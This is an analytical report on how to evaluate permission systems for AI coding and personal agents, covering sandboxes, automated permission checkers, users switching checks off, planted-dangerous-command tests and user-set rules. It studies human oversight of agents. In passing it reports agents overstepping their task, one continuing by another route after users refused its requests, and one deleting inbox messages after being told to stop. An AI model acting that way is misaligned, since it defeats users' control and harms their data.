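Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. If the same reduction held elsewhere, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor, stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different events in different products, so the percentages don't show which sandbox works better.

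An agent can also keep running without making progress. In Cursor's internal benchmark, agents kept retrying the same blocked command until the engineers changed the error output to show which sandbox limit had blocked it. Counting prompts would not have revealed this wasted work.

Adding a permission checker removes most of the remaining stops. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have prompted the user without the checker. The checker approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped for the user only three times. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in stops at roughly 200-fold. Without the sandbox, the checker would have had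 about 14 times as many actions to review.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Much of that increase occurs simply because the new default usually doesn't ask for approval, and a checker that approved everything would increase the time between interruptions even more.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't show that the checker cut blocks tenfold, because the 4% covers only the small share of actions that reach the checker, and the 40% comes from selected organisations. The 7% figure doesn't show how many interruptions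 each chat had.

Prompts become rarer when a sandbox contains an action, but also when a user stops requiring approval, so fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less risk. Which prompts disappear matters more than how many. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls on its public API were irreversible. If the same share of prompts concerned irreversible actions, a harness could drop 99% of prompts and still request approval for every irreversible action, or drop only 1% and request approval for none of them.

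### Users who switch protection off

Many Claude Code users had loosened their permission settings by June 2026, two months before the checker became the default. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had almost equally permissive rules for interpreters such as `python`.

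Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. If not, about 24% of all users had a broad one, so these settings were common either way.

The same figures show that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This groups someone who always works without checks with someone who once stopped prompts for a harmless command. A more useful figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

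Settings alone don't show why people changed them. Some users may bypass checks inside a disposable container, where prompts would add little protection. But other evidence suggests that the friction checks cause is an important reason for bypassing them. Trębacz and colleagues report that restrictions frustrated users and led some to choose full access. They also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that launches Codex without its usual restrictions. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a business-software company, towards bypassing checks entirely.

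When Anthropic changed the default in August, users who had set a different one could keep it, although some received a one-time offer to switch. In auto mode, Anthropic suspends allow rules known to permit arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the checker. Its list of such rules is incomplete, and the suspended rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. The same settings file can therefore give very different protection in two sessions.

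Evaluators should therefore measure protection as people have it configured. Consider an invented product whose strict permission check stops 90% of the harmful actions it reviews. Agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions across all users' sessions:

| Setting in the session | Harmful actions attempted | Actions the check reviews | Actions it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check fully on | 500 | 500 | 450 |
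| Check on, with a broad allow rule | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| Check off | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 600 | 540 |

The strict check stops 54% of harmful actions in practice. Suppose a milder check stops 80% of the harmful actions it reviews, but causes so little trouble that nobody writes broad rules and only 50 of the 1,000 harmful actions occur with it off. It would then stop 760, or 76%. A laboratory test with both checks fully on would rank them in the wrong order. It would also overstate how much work the strict check prevents, because many users have partly disabled it.

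This calculation should weight each setting by the harmful actions that occur under it, not by its share of sessions. The two can differ because users may switch checks off mainly for throwaway projects or mainly for long unattended jobs. Usage records can show which settings were used, but an evaluator still has to estimate how risky the work is under each one.

### Who adopts a permission checker, and for which work

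Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the checker, developers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say whether they are compared with other developers or with themselves before they switched. If they are compared with other developers, the checker may have caused none of the difference, because developers who already produced 20 pull requests a month might have been more likely to adopt it than those who produced 16.

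*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied AI adoption at a software company using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Early adopters' output was nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers even before they adopted AI tools, so the study compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use. The same method would suit a study of a permission checker, though these results don't show what effect a checker would have.

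In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that the autonomy they reported giving their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of development work. Comparing sessions with and without automatic approval therefore partly means comparing different people.

Anthropic's change of default in August offers a better test than voluntary adoption. Enterprise customers got the new default later, so an evaluator could compare how output changed among customers who had the new default and those who didn't yet. The first group should include people who switched back, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. Enterprise and other customers differ, so the evaluator would also have to check that their output had followed similar trends before August.

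Individual users also choose different settings for different tasks. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does so when the agent reviews colleagues' pull requests. If many people do this, sessions with manual approval will involve more sensitive work, which complicates any comparison of harm or blocks between the two modes.

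The mix of tasks also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. If users interrupted 10% of turns in those sessions and 5% in others, and every session had the same number of turns, this shift alone would lower the overall interruption rate from 6.7% to 6.0%. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing rates within each kind of task, or by applying the same task mix to both periods.

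Figures from inside AI companies may not apply to other users. Johnston and colleagues found that only 10.7% of Codex users at OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time during one week in June 2026, compared with 67.4% of users in other organisations. OpenAI's staff have more experience with agents and no usage limits, so fewer prompts would probably change their work more than a typical customer's.

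### Output beyond pull requests

Even if a checker causes developers to produce more pull requests, someone has to review them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer had nearly doubled ten months after management set doubling as a target. The load on each reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up. The count of merged pull requests didn't include the extra work for reviewers.

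In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of agent-written code survived into the code users committed. The share was 65% when the agent wrote almost all the code, but they warn that those users may have checked the code less closely. Survival is therefore a better measure of output when combined with the number of later faults and the time people spent on review.

Jellyfish Research found about 20 times as many commits per turn in the longest 0.1% of turns as in the shortest 90%. But the longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes and the median turn lasted one minute, so the longest turns probably produced fewer commits per minute. Long runs may still be a good use of an agent overnight, while its owner is asleep, but this result isn't evidence that they make the agent itself more productive.

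Anthropic has also tried to measure whether sessions achieve their purpose. It counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user got what they wanted and the record contains firm evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. This reflects value better than a count of pull requests does, but the records can't show whether anyone used the result. An evaluator would have to check later, for instance after a month, whether the code is still in use and how many hours people spent reviewing and repairing it.

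## Testing whether users notice a request they should refuse

Usage records show how often people approve an agent's requests, but not whether they knew what they were approving. To find that out, an evaluator has to check whether the person noticed the request, understood its effect and wanted that effect, and whether the action fell within the task.

Each of the four can fail separately. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning out-of-date parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Suppose the harness had first shown the user that command in a permission prompt.

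| What to check | How it could fail here | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The user clicks "allow" without reading | Stop the session and ask what the last request was |
| Understood | The user thinks the command deletes only copies on their own computer | Ask what the command would change and what it could not change |
| Wanted | The user knows colleagues may need the branches but approves to get the job finished | Ask whether they would have run the command themselves |
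| Within the task | The user meant only the branches on their own computer | Have the user write down the limits of the task beforehand |

A user may also want an action that wasn't part of the original task. If an agent offers to fix a second bug and the user gladly accepts, an evaluator shouldn't count the fix as overreach that the user failed to notice, even though it expands the task.

Whether users understand a request depends partly on the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them by showing commands but not their effects on files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), technical users can judge a request from the raw command but other users typically can't, and some tools, including Gemini CLI, add an explanation of the risk. Before testing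 users, an evaluator should check that a careful expert could tell from the prompt alone that the request should be refused.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but says such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

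Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests should be refused. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads a prompt would approve 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 300 requests, at least 290 of them harmless, so the approval rate alone would suggest that they refuse too often. But those 300 refusals could include all ten dangerous requests or none, so the users' miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

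People also have reasons to refuse other than danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more than single prompts. They may, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan bundles 16 decisions and users object to each one independently 3% of the time, they will reject 39% of plans without reading any more carefully than they read single prompts. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to revise it, since little work has been done yet. The 39% rejection rate shows that Claude Code users don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't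 measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

### Planting a dangerous command

An evaluator can avoid the base-rate problem by planting a request that users should certainly refuse and recording whether they do. Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also had its permission checker judge the same commands.

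The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the checker allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
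| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. Presumably some of these commands had no obvious signs of harm.

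The table applies to people who have to answer every prompt. People who saw only a few requests a day, the ones the checker was unsure about, might do better, but the study didn't test this.

Testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The drop suggests habituation but doesn't establish it, because each tester saw only one planted command and the two figures therefore compare different people. If the timing of the command wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing or how many testers each figure includes.

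Habituation during the session also explains little of the overall result. If the testers had kept refusing 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would still have approved five out of six. Either they already had the habit before the session or fatigue was not the main problem.

### Would people do better with their own files at risk?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which can make people less careful. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) measured this effect by asking 67 customers of one bank to do tasks on its website while software on the laptop produced increasingly alarming signs that the connection was insecure. The 39 customers who played the part of an invented customer behaved significantly less securely than the 28 who used their own accounts.

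The last sign was a full-page warning in place of the password page. According to *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, 53% of participants went past it and logged in, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did. That implies nearly two-thirds of the role players did. If real stakes reduced misses on agent prompts in the same proportion, the testers would have caught about half of the dangerous commands. This estimate is crude because it borrows a ratio from online banking, but it suggests that the checker could still do much better than real users even if they caught far more than 13.6%.

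Even people using their own accounts may behave differently in a study. *Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the bank experiment overestimates how often people ignore security indicators in real life, because its design doesn't account for the psychology of taking part in research. Participants may reasonably assume that a university wouldn't let anyone steal from them.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the checker. Users may save manual approval for riskier work, as the Gusto engineer does, which could explain some of the difference. Flagged sessions also can't show how many dangerous requests people refused.

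It is also unclear whether the testers could recognize the danger. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, and a chart caption quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) calls them paid developers. The article doesn't mention asking them what they thought the command would do. Some may have read the command carefully and not understood it. Fewer prompts wouldn't help those testers, but a clearer explanation might.

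### Vigilance or general caution

With one planted command per person, the study can't distinguish a small group of people who always catch such commands from a large group who occasionally do. With two, 13.6% of people would catch both if the same people always notice, but fewer than 2% would if everyone has a 13.6% chance each time. A company could pick better reviewers in the first case but would have to change the prompts in the second.

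Nor does Anthropic report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refuses 14% of all prompts at random will also catch about 14% of the dangerous ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, uses both rates to separate two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before refusing. The formula for sensitivity is

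d′ = z(share of dangerous requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell the two kinds apart.

Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in the session, as Claude Code's users do overall. Their d′ would then be 0.93. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, their d′ would have dropped to 0.24, which is close to guessing. But if they refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts by then, their d′ would still be 0.93, and they would just have become more willing to approve prompts. The drop from 17% to 5% in refusals of prompts they should have refused is consistent with either explanation.

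Users who are merely cautious can also appear vigilant. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people oversaw recordings of an agent using manipulative interfaces, and skipping ahead counted as disagreeing with the agent. A participant who skipped at the first sign of trouble would avoid tricks they hadn't noticed, so the researchers also analyzed transcripts to learn why people avoided a trick or fell for it.

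### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied the same problem in baggage screening and medical imaging, where people search for something that is rarely there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

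People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they change their criterion for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

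The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Agent users get similar feedback when they approve a command and the work continues with no visible problem.

Inattention may also cause users to miss requests they should refuse. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. This is compatible with a change in criterion, since a person whose mind has wandered will tend to give the usual answer, which for permission prompts is "allow".

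Planting extra targets can make people more vigilant. Airport scanners already add images of fictitious weapons to scans of real bags, mainly to train and monitor the screeners. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained one. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped the students find more of the ordinary targets. In the version closest to airport practice, most or all of the added trials contained a T, which raised the overall share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added trials had contained that kind.

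So people tested with many planted dangerous requests will be more alert than ordinary users, especially to that kind of danger. Even one planted command in 50 prompts is 20 times the rate in the example of 10 in 10,000. In Anthropic's study, the extra alertness would have made the testers look better than real users, while the lack of personal stakes would have made them look worse, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

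### What practitioners say they consider

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most considered the action's scope and risk and whether it fitted the task. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing in an isolated environment. Two-thirds were less willing if a request didn't match the task. 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant full administrative rights.

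These rules are sensible, but people trust read-only access more than they should, because reading a private key is the first step in leaking it. People can also apply the rules only to requests they have read. Respondents could choose several answers, and 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

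Practitioners also differ in how closely they watch the agent. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect it when necessary, 52% check the result at the end and 40% let it run with little monitoring. They watch more closely when the work is important or risky, but they may check less when facing a deadline. One interviewee described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

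The interviews also show why task fit needs a separate check. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which the permission allowed but the task didn't call for. Another refused several requests, but the agent continued by a different route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

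Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. Hearing about these problems probably didn't cause the lack of close review, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to prevent it.

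These are self-reports. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with testers missing 86% of dangerous commands, although the two studies involved different people. But self-reports aren't always inflated. In the 2012 Android research, what people said about their last installation closely matched what others did in the laboratory. People probably answer more accurately about one recent occasion than about their habits. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 113-person comparison of permission designs in which people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

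### How to run the test

One planted request per person is enough for a basic test, and adding participants is more useful than adding planted requests. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 185 people if the true catch rate is near 14%, and about 385 if it is near 50%. Detecting an improvement from 14% to 20% between two prompt designs requires about 600 people per design.

To learn whether users catch dangerous requests consistently, the evaluator can plant a second one in a session on another day, without revealing beforehand that the first was a test. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. The harness should also respond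 to a refused plant as it would to any other refusal, so that the response doesn't reveal the test.

A reasonable frequency is one dangerous request in every 50 to 100. Placing it at random allows researchers to attribute any decline in the catch rate over the session to the number of prompts. Truly dangerous requests are probably rarer in ordinary use, and Caruso and colleagues found few search studies with targets in fewer than 1% of trials. Testing a second group at a different frequency would show how much the catch rate depends on rarity.

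The obviousness of the danger can determine the result. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. An evaluator should therefore use several levels and give each dangerous request a harmless counterpart that looks similar:

| Danger | Planted request | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious from the command | Delete the user's home folder | Delete a temporary build folder |
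| Visible in one detail | Push code to an unknown server | Push code to the team's server |
| Visible only from the task | Push code when the user asked only for tests | Push code when the user asked for a push |

Each participant gets one of the dangerous requests and several harmless counterparts. The share of harmless counterparts a participant refuses is their false-block rate, which the evaluator needs to calculate d′. Running the permission checker on the same requests gives a two-by-two table like the one above.

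Participants should work in a disposable environment on a copy of their own project, so that they care about the outcome. Schechter and colleagues deceived participants only by making them believe they were less secure than they really were, a rule that also suits studies of agents. The harness can display a dangerous command, but it must never run one, even if the participant approves it. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the deception to participants.

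The evaluator should log how long each prompt stays on screen and stop the session soon after the planted request, while the participant can still remember it. The evaluator should first ask participants to describe the last few requests in their own words. Participants who can't describe the planted request probably didn't notice it. Those who can should then be asked what the command would have changed, whether they wanted that change and whether it was part of the task.

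Confidence is a poor indicator of whether someone caught the problem. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, so they would help only in a test with more than one session.

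People who refused the planted request also need to be asked why. A refusal doesn't show that someone noticed the problem if they refused because they preferred to run the command themselves.

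## Testing rules set in advance and predicted preferences

Standing rules depend on the idea that someone who misses a dangerous request during a busy session might decide better beforehand, with time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea on 113 people in the US without professional software backgrounds. Those who set their own rules stopped less overreach than those who answered a prompt for every action.

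### A simulated day with an assistant

All participants supervised the same scripted assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to wrapping up a trip. The stated tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The script contained no attacker, and some of the overreach looked helpful.

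One group chose whether to allow or deny each action. For another group, a model had reviewed each action in advance and either let it run or passed it to the participant. The last group set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

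| | Prompt for every action | Automated review plus prompts | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Intervention time, including rule setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The assistant completed 94.1% of required actions with a prompt for every action and 96.9% with automated review. Completion also stayed high under users' own rules. After statistical adjustment, those rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than a prompt for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that gap was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

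The reviewing model passed all seven overreach actions to participants and approved none itself. The 53.9%, like the 59.6%, therefore measures people's decisions. A model that missed some overreach would have produced a worse result.

### Most of the rules left the decision for later

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They made a decision in advance in only 26, allowing a category in ten and forbidding one in 16. Under the "ask" rules, participants reviewed 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants had explicitly approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

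This group approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than the other groups did. Some of the difference arises because people who had forbidden a category never got prompts about it, so the 66.8% approval rate excludes those most likely to refuse. Counting every "never" rule as a refusal and every "allow" rule as an approval lowers the rate only to 60.4%, still 20 points above the rate for the group that answered every prompt.

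The rarity of overreach doesn't explain the difference either. People tend to miss rare targets, but the group that saw every action refused more of the overreach than the group with its own rules, even though overreach made up 39% of its prompts, compared with 52% for the other group.

Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't show this, because the designs differed in several ways. An evaluator could test it by having half the participants set rules and then showing everyone the same prompts regardless of those rules.

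The drop in prompts also overstates the effort that the rules saved. Participants with rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who had to allow or deny every action, but five of these were for the harmless actions that ran automatically, so participants' own rules removed only about two.

Setting the rules took about 31 seconds per person, and answering the remaining prompts took about 98 seconds. If a second day were the same, someone with rules already in place would save roughly 45 seconds compared with answering every prompt. For the single day Yan tested, the adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Yan expects the savings to build up over longer use.

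Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control. Their ratings of effort, uncertainty, control, understanding and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably between the rules and either alternative. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed that one design let through much more overreach.

### Later recruitment and simulated stakes

The first 100 submissions left only 16 usable participants in the group with its own rules. Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone. Because these 19 weren't randomly assigned, they might have differed from the rest in ways that affected the result. They didn't create the gap, though, since among the randomly assigned participants alone, the rules still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than prompts for everything and 19.0 points less than automated review.

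The initial split of 34, 44 and 16 is harder to explain. If each design was equally likely, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 600 studies. More people may have given up when they had to set rules, in which case those who stayed could be unusual. Evaluators should report how many people start each design as well as how many finish.

The assistant had no access to participants' real money, messages or accounts, so real users might block more overreach than these figures suggest. Since all three groups faced the same imaginary stakes, this affects the individual percentages more than the differences between the groups. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show whether people improve their rules after using them for a while.

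### What the task authorised and what the user prefers

Yan judged actions by two separate standards. Task authorisation depends on whether the assigned task required the action. Personal preference depends on whether the user wants the assistant to take that kind of action automatically, ask first or never take it. To measure preference, Yan asked participants about eight short examples before the simulated day began.

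Judging an action by the task can conflict with judging it by the user's preferences. Nobody asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, so the call counted as overreach. Yet 88% of the people who saw every prompt approved the call, as did all 31 people whose own rules sent them the prompt. These approvals were failures by the standard of the task, but many of the users probably wanted the call. The task did require the airport ride, but a user might still want the assistant to ask before spending $35. An assistant that booked the ride without asking would then follow the task but violate the user's preference.

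Leaving out the airport call raises the blocking rate from about 60% to 68% for people who answered every prompt, and from about 40% to roughly 45% for people with their own rules. This one debatable action therefore changes the blocking rates but not the main result. An evaluator should report both standards and also ask users afterwards whether they were happy with each action that ran, as Yan did on the final screen.

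Users' own rules didn't bring outcomes closer to their earlier preferences. Agreement was 74% under automated review, and Yan's adjusted estimate for users' own rules was about three points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. In 56 cases, a participant had first said the assistant should never do something, then set an "ask" rule that covered it and later got a prompt about it. Participants approved 24 of those requests. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details or clicked without much thought.

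### Whether narrower rules would help

A single rule for all spending covers both a ride the user needs and a lounge pass nobody requested. "Allow" would permit both and "never" would block both, so "ask" is a sensible choice for someone who wants only the ride. Yan's preference questions give a rough idea of how often this happened. For 53 of the 114 "ask" rules, the participant had given different answers to the two examples in that category, and a narrower rule might have captured the difference. For another 51, the participant had answered "ask me first" both times, so narrower rules probably wouldn't have changed those.

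Private information was a special case because both actions in that category were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting any required work, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, and someone planning a real week might well want an assistant to read a bank statement.

Some practitioners are also reluctant to set rules in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time. Other developers allow too much, for example through broad "allow" rules in their Claude Code settings. Yan suggests that the interface preview which actions would still trigger a prompt under a rule, and that after several approvals it propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

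The software that runs an agent's actions also has to enforce the rule. Yan cites a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. The instruction was part of the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

To enforce a category rule, the harness must identify which tools belong to the category. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their names, descriptions and expected inputs, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The simulated rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Because the classifier sorts tools rather than individual uses of them, it also can't distinguish a message to a roommate from one to a stranger. The experiment with participants used categories that Yan had checked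 by hand, so the rules would probably work less well in real use than they did in the experiment.

### Predicting what the user would answer

If people won't settle decisions in advance, a system could try to learn from their past answers, as the phone classifier did. Agents make this harder because they may request types of data that nobody listed beforehand. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant by working through 20 permission scenarios, such as a travel tool requesting passport details to book a flight. For each item of data, participants chose whether to share it always, share it this time, refuse it this time or never share it. In five scenarios, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

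The researchers combined two ways of predicting a person's answers. They gave a language model the person's earlier answers, age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. They also used collaborative filtering, a method common in recommendation systems, to recommend answers based on those of people who had answered similarly. The language model received the most confident of these recommendations and made the final prediction.

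The combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse and refused 14.8% of those they wanted to grant. But Wu and colleagues scored only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of answers in their breakdown by domain. The other answers applied to one occasion and left the next decision open, much like Yan's "ask" rules. The accuracy figure therefore leaves out the requests that people most wanted to decide for themselves.

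Most of the scored answers were also permissive (5,244 of 7,563 were "always"), so a system that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. The predictor roughly halved the error rate, from 31% to 15%. Without any of the user's earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly lower than sharing everything, but it refused about 69% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. Answers from one to four earlier scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

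Wu and colleagues could reach 94.4% accuracy by using only the most confident predictions, which covered 25.9% of the scored requests. This may be a reasonable way to remove routine prompts, but the user would still have to answer about three in four requests.

Accuracy also varied greatly between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst. The system was right 49% of the time about one person who generally shared data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but refused for shopping, finance and social ones. As on phones, people whose decisions depend on context were harder to predict.

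Users would quickly notice some of the errors. The system refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people were willing to grant, which would interrupt many purchases. Wrongly granted requests are easier to miss. The system granted 28.6% of the requests for employment details that people wanted to refuse, and a user might never learn that it had shared the data.

A system that perfectly predicted users' choices would match their preferences, but it would also share data the task didn't need, because users do so themselves. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they correctly thought it didn't. An evaluator should therefore check predictions against what the task requires as well as what the user would have answered.

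A questionnaire is a poor substitute for past decisions. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether nine language models could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, based on what each person had said about themselves. The best model matched 40.4% of answers. Most questions had four or five options, so this figure isn't comparable to accuracy on a yes-or-no choice. Telling the models about a person's attitudes and experience with AI raised average accuracy by only 3.3 points compared with telling them nothing about the person. Heavy users of AI were the hardest to predict, and they may also be the people who most need fewer prompts.

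### Turning one decision into a broader rule

A system can also extend a single answer to similar cases. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants and compared them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. According to Yan, one assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

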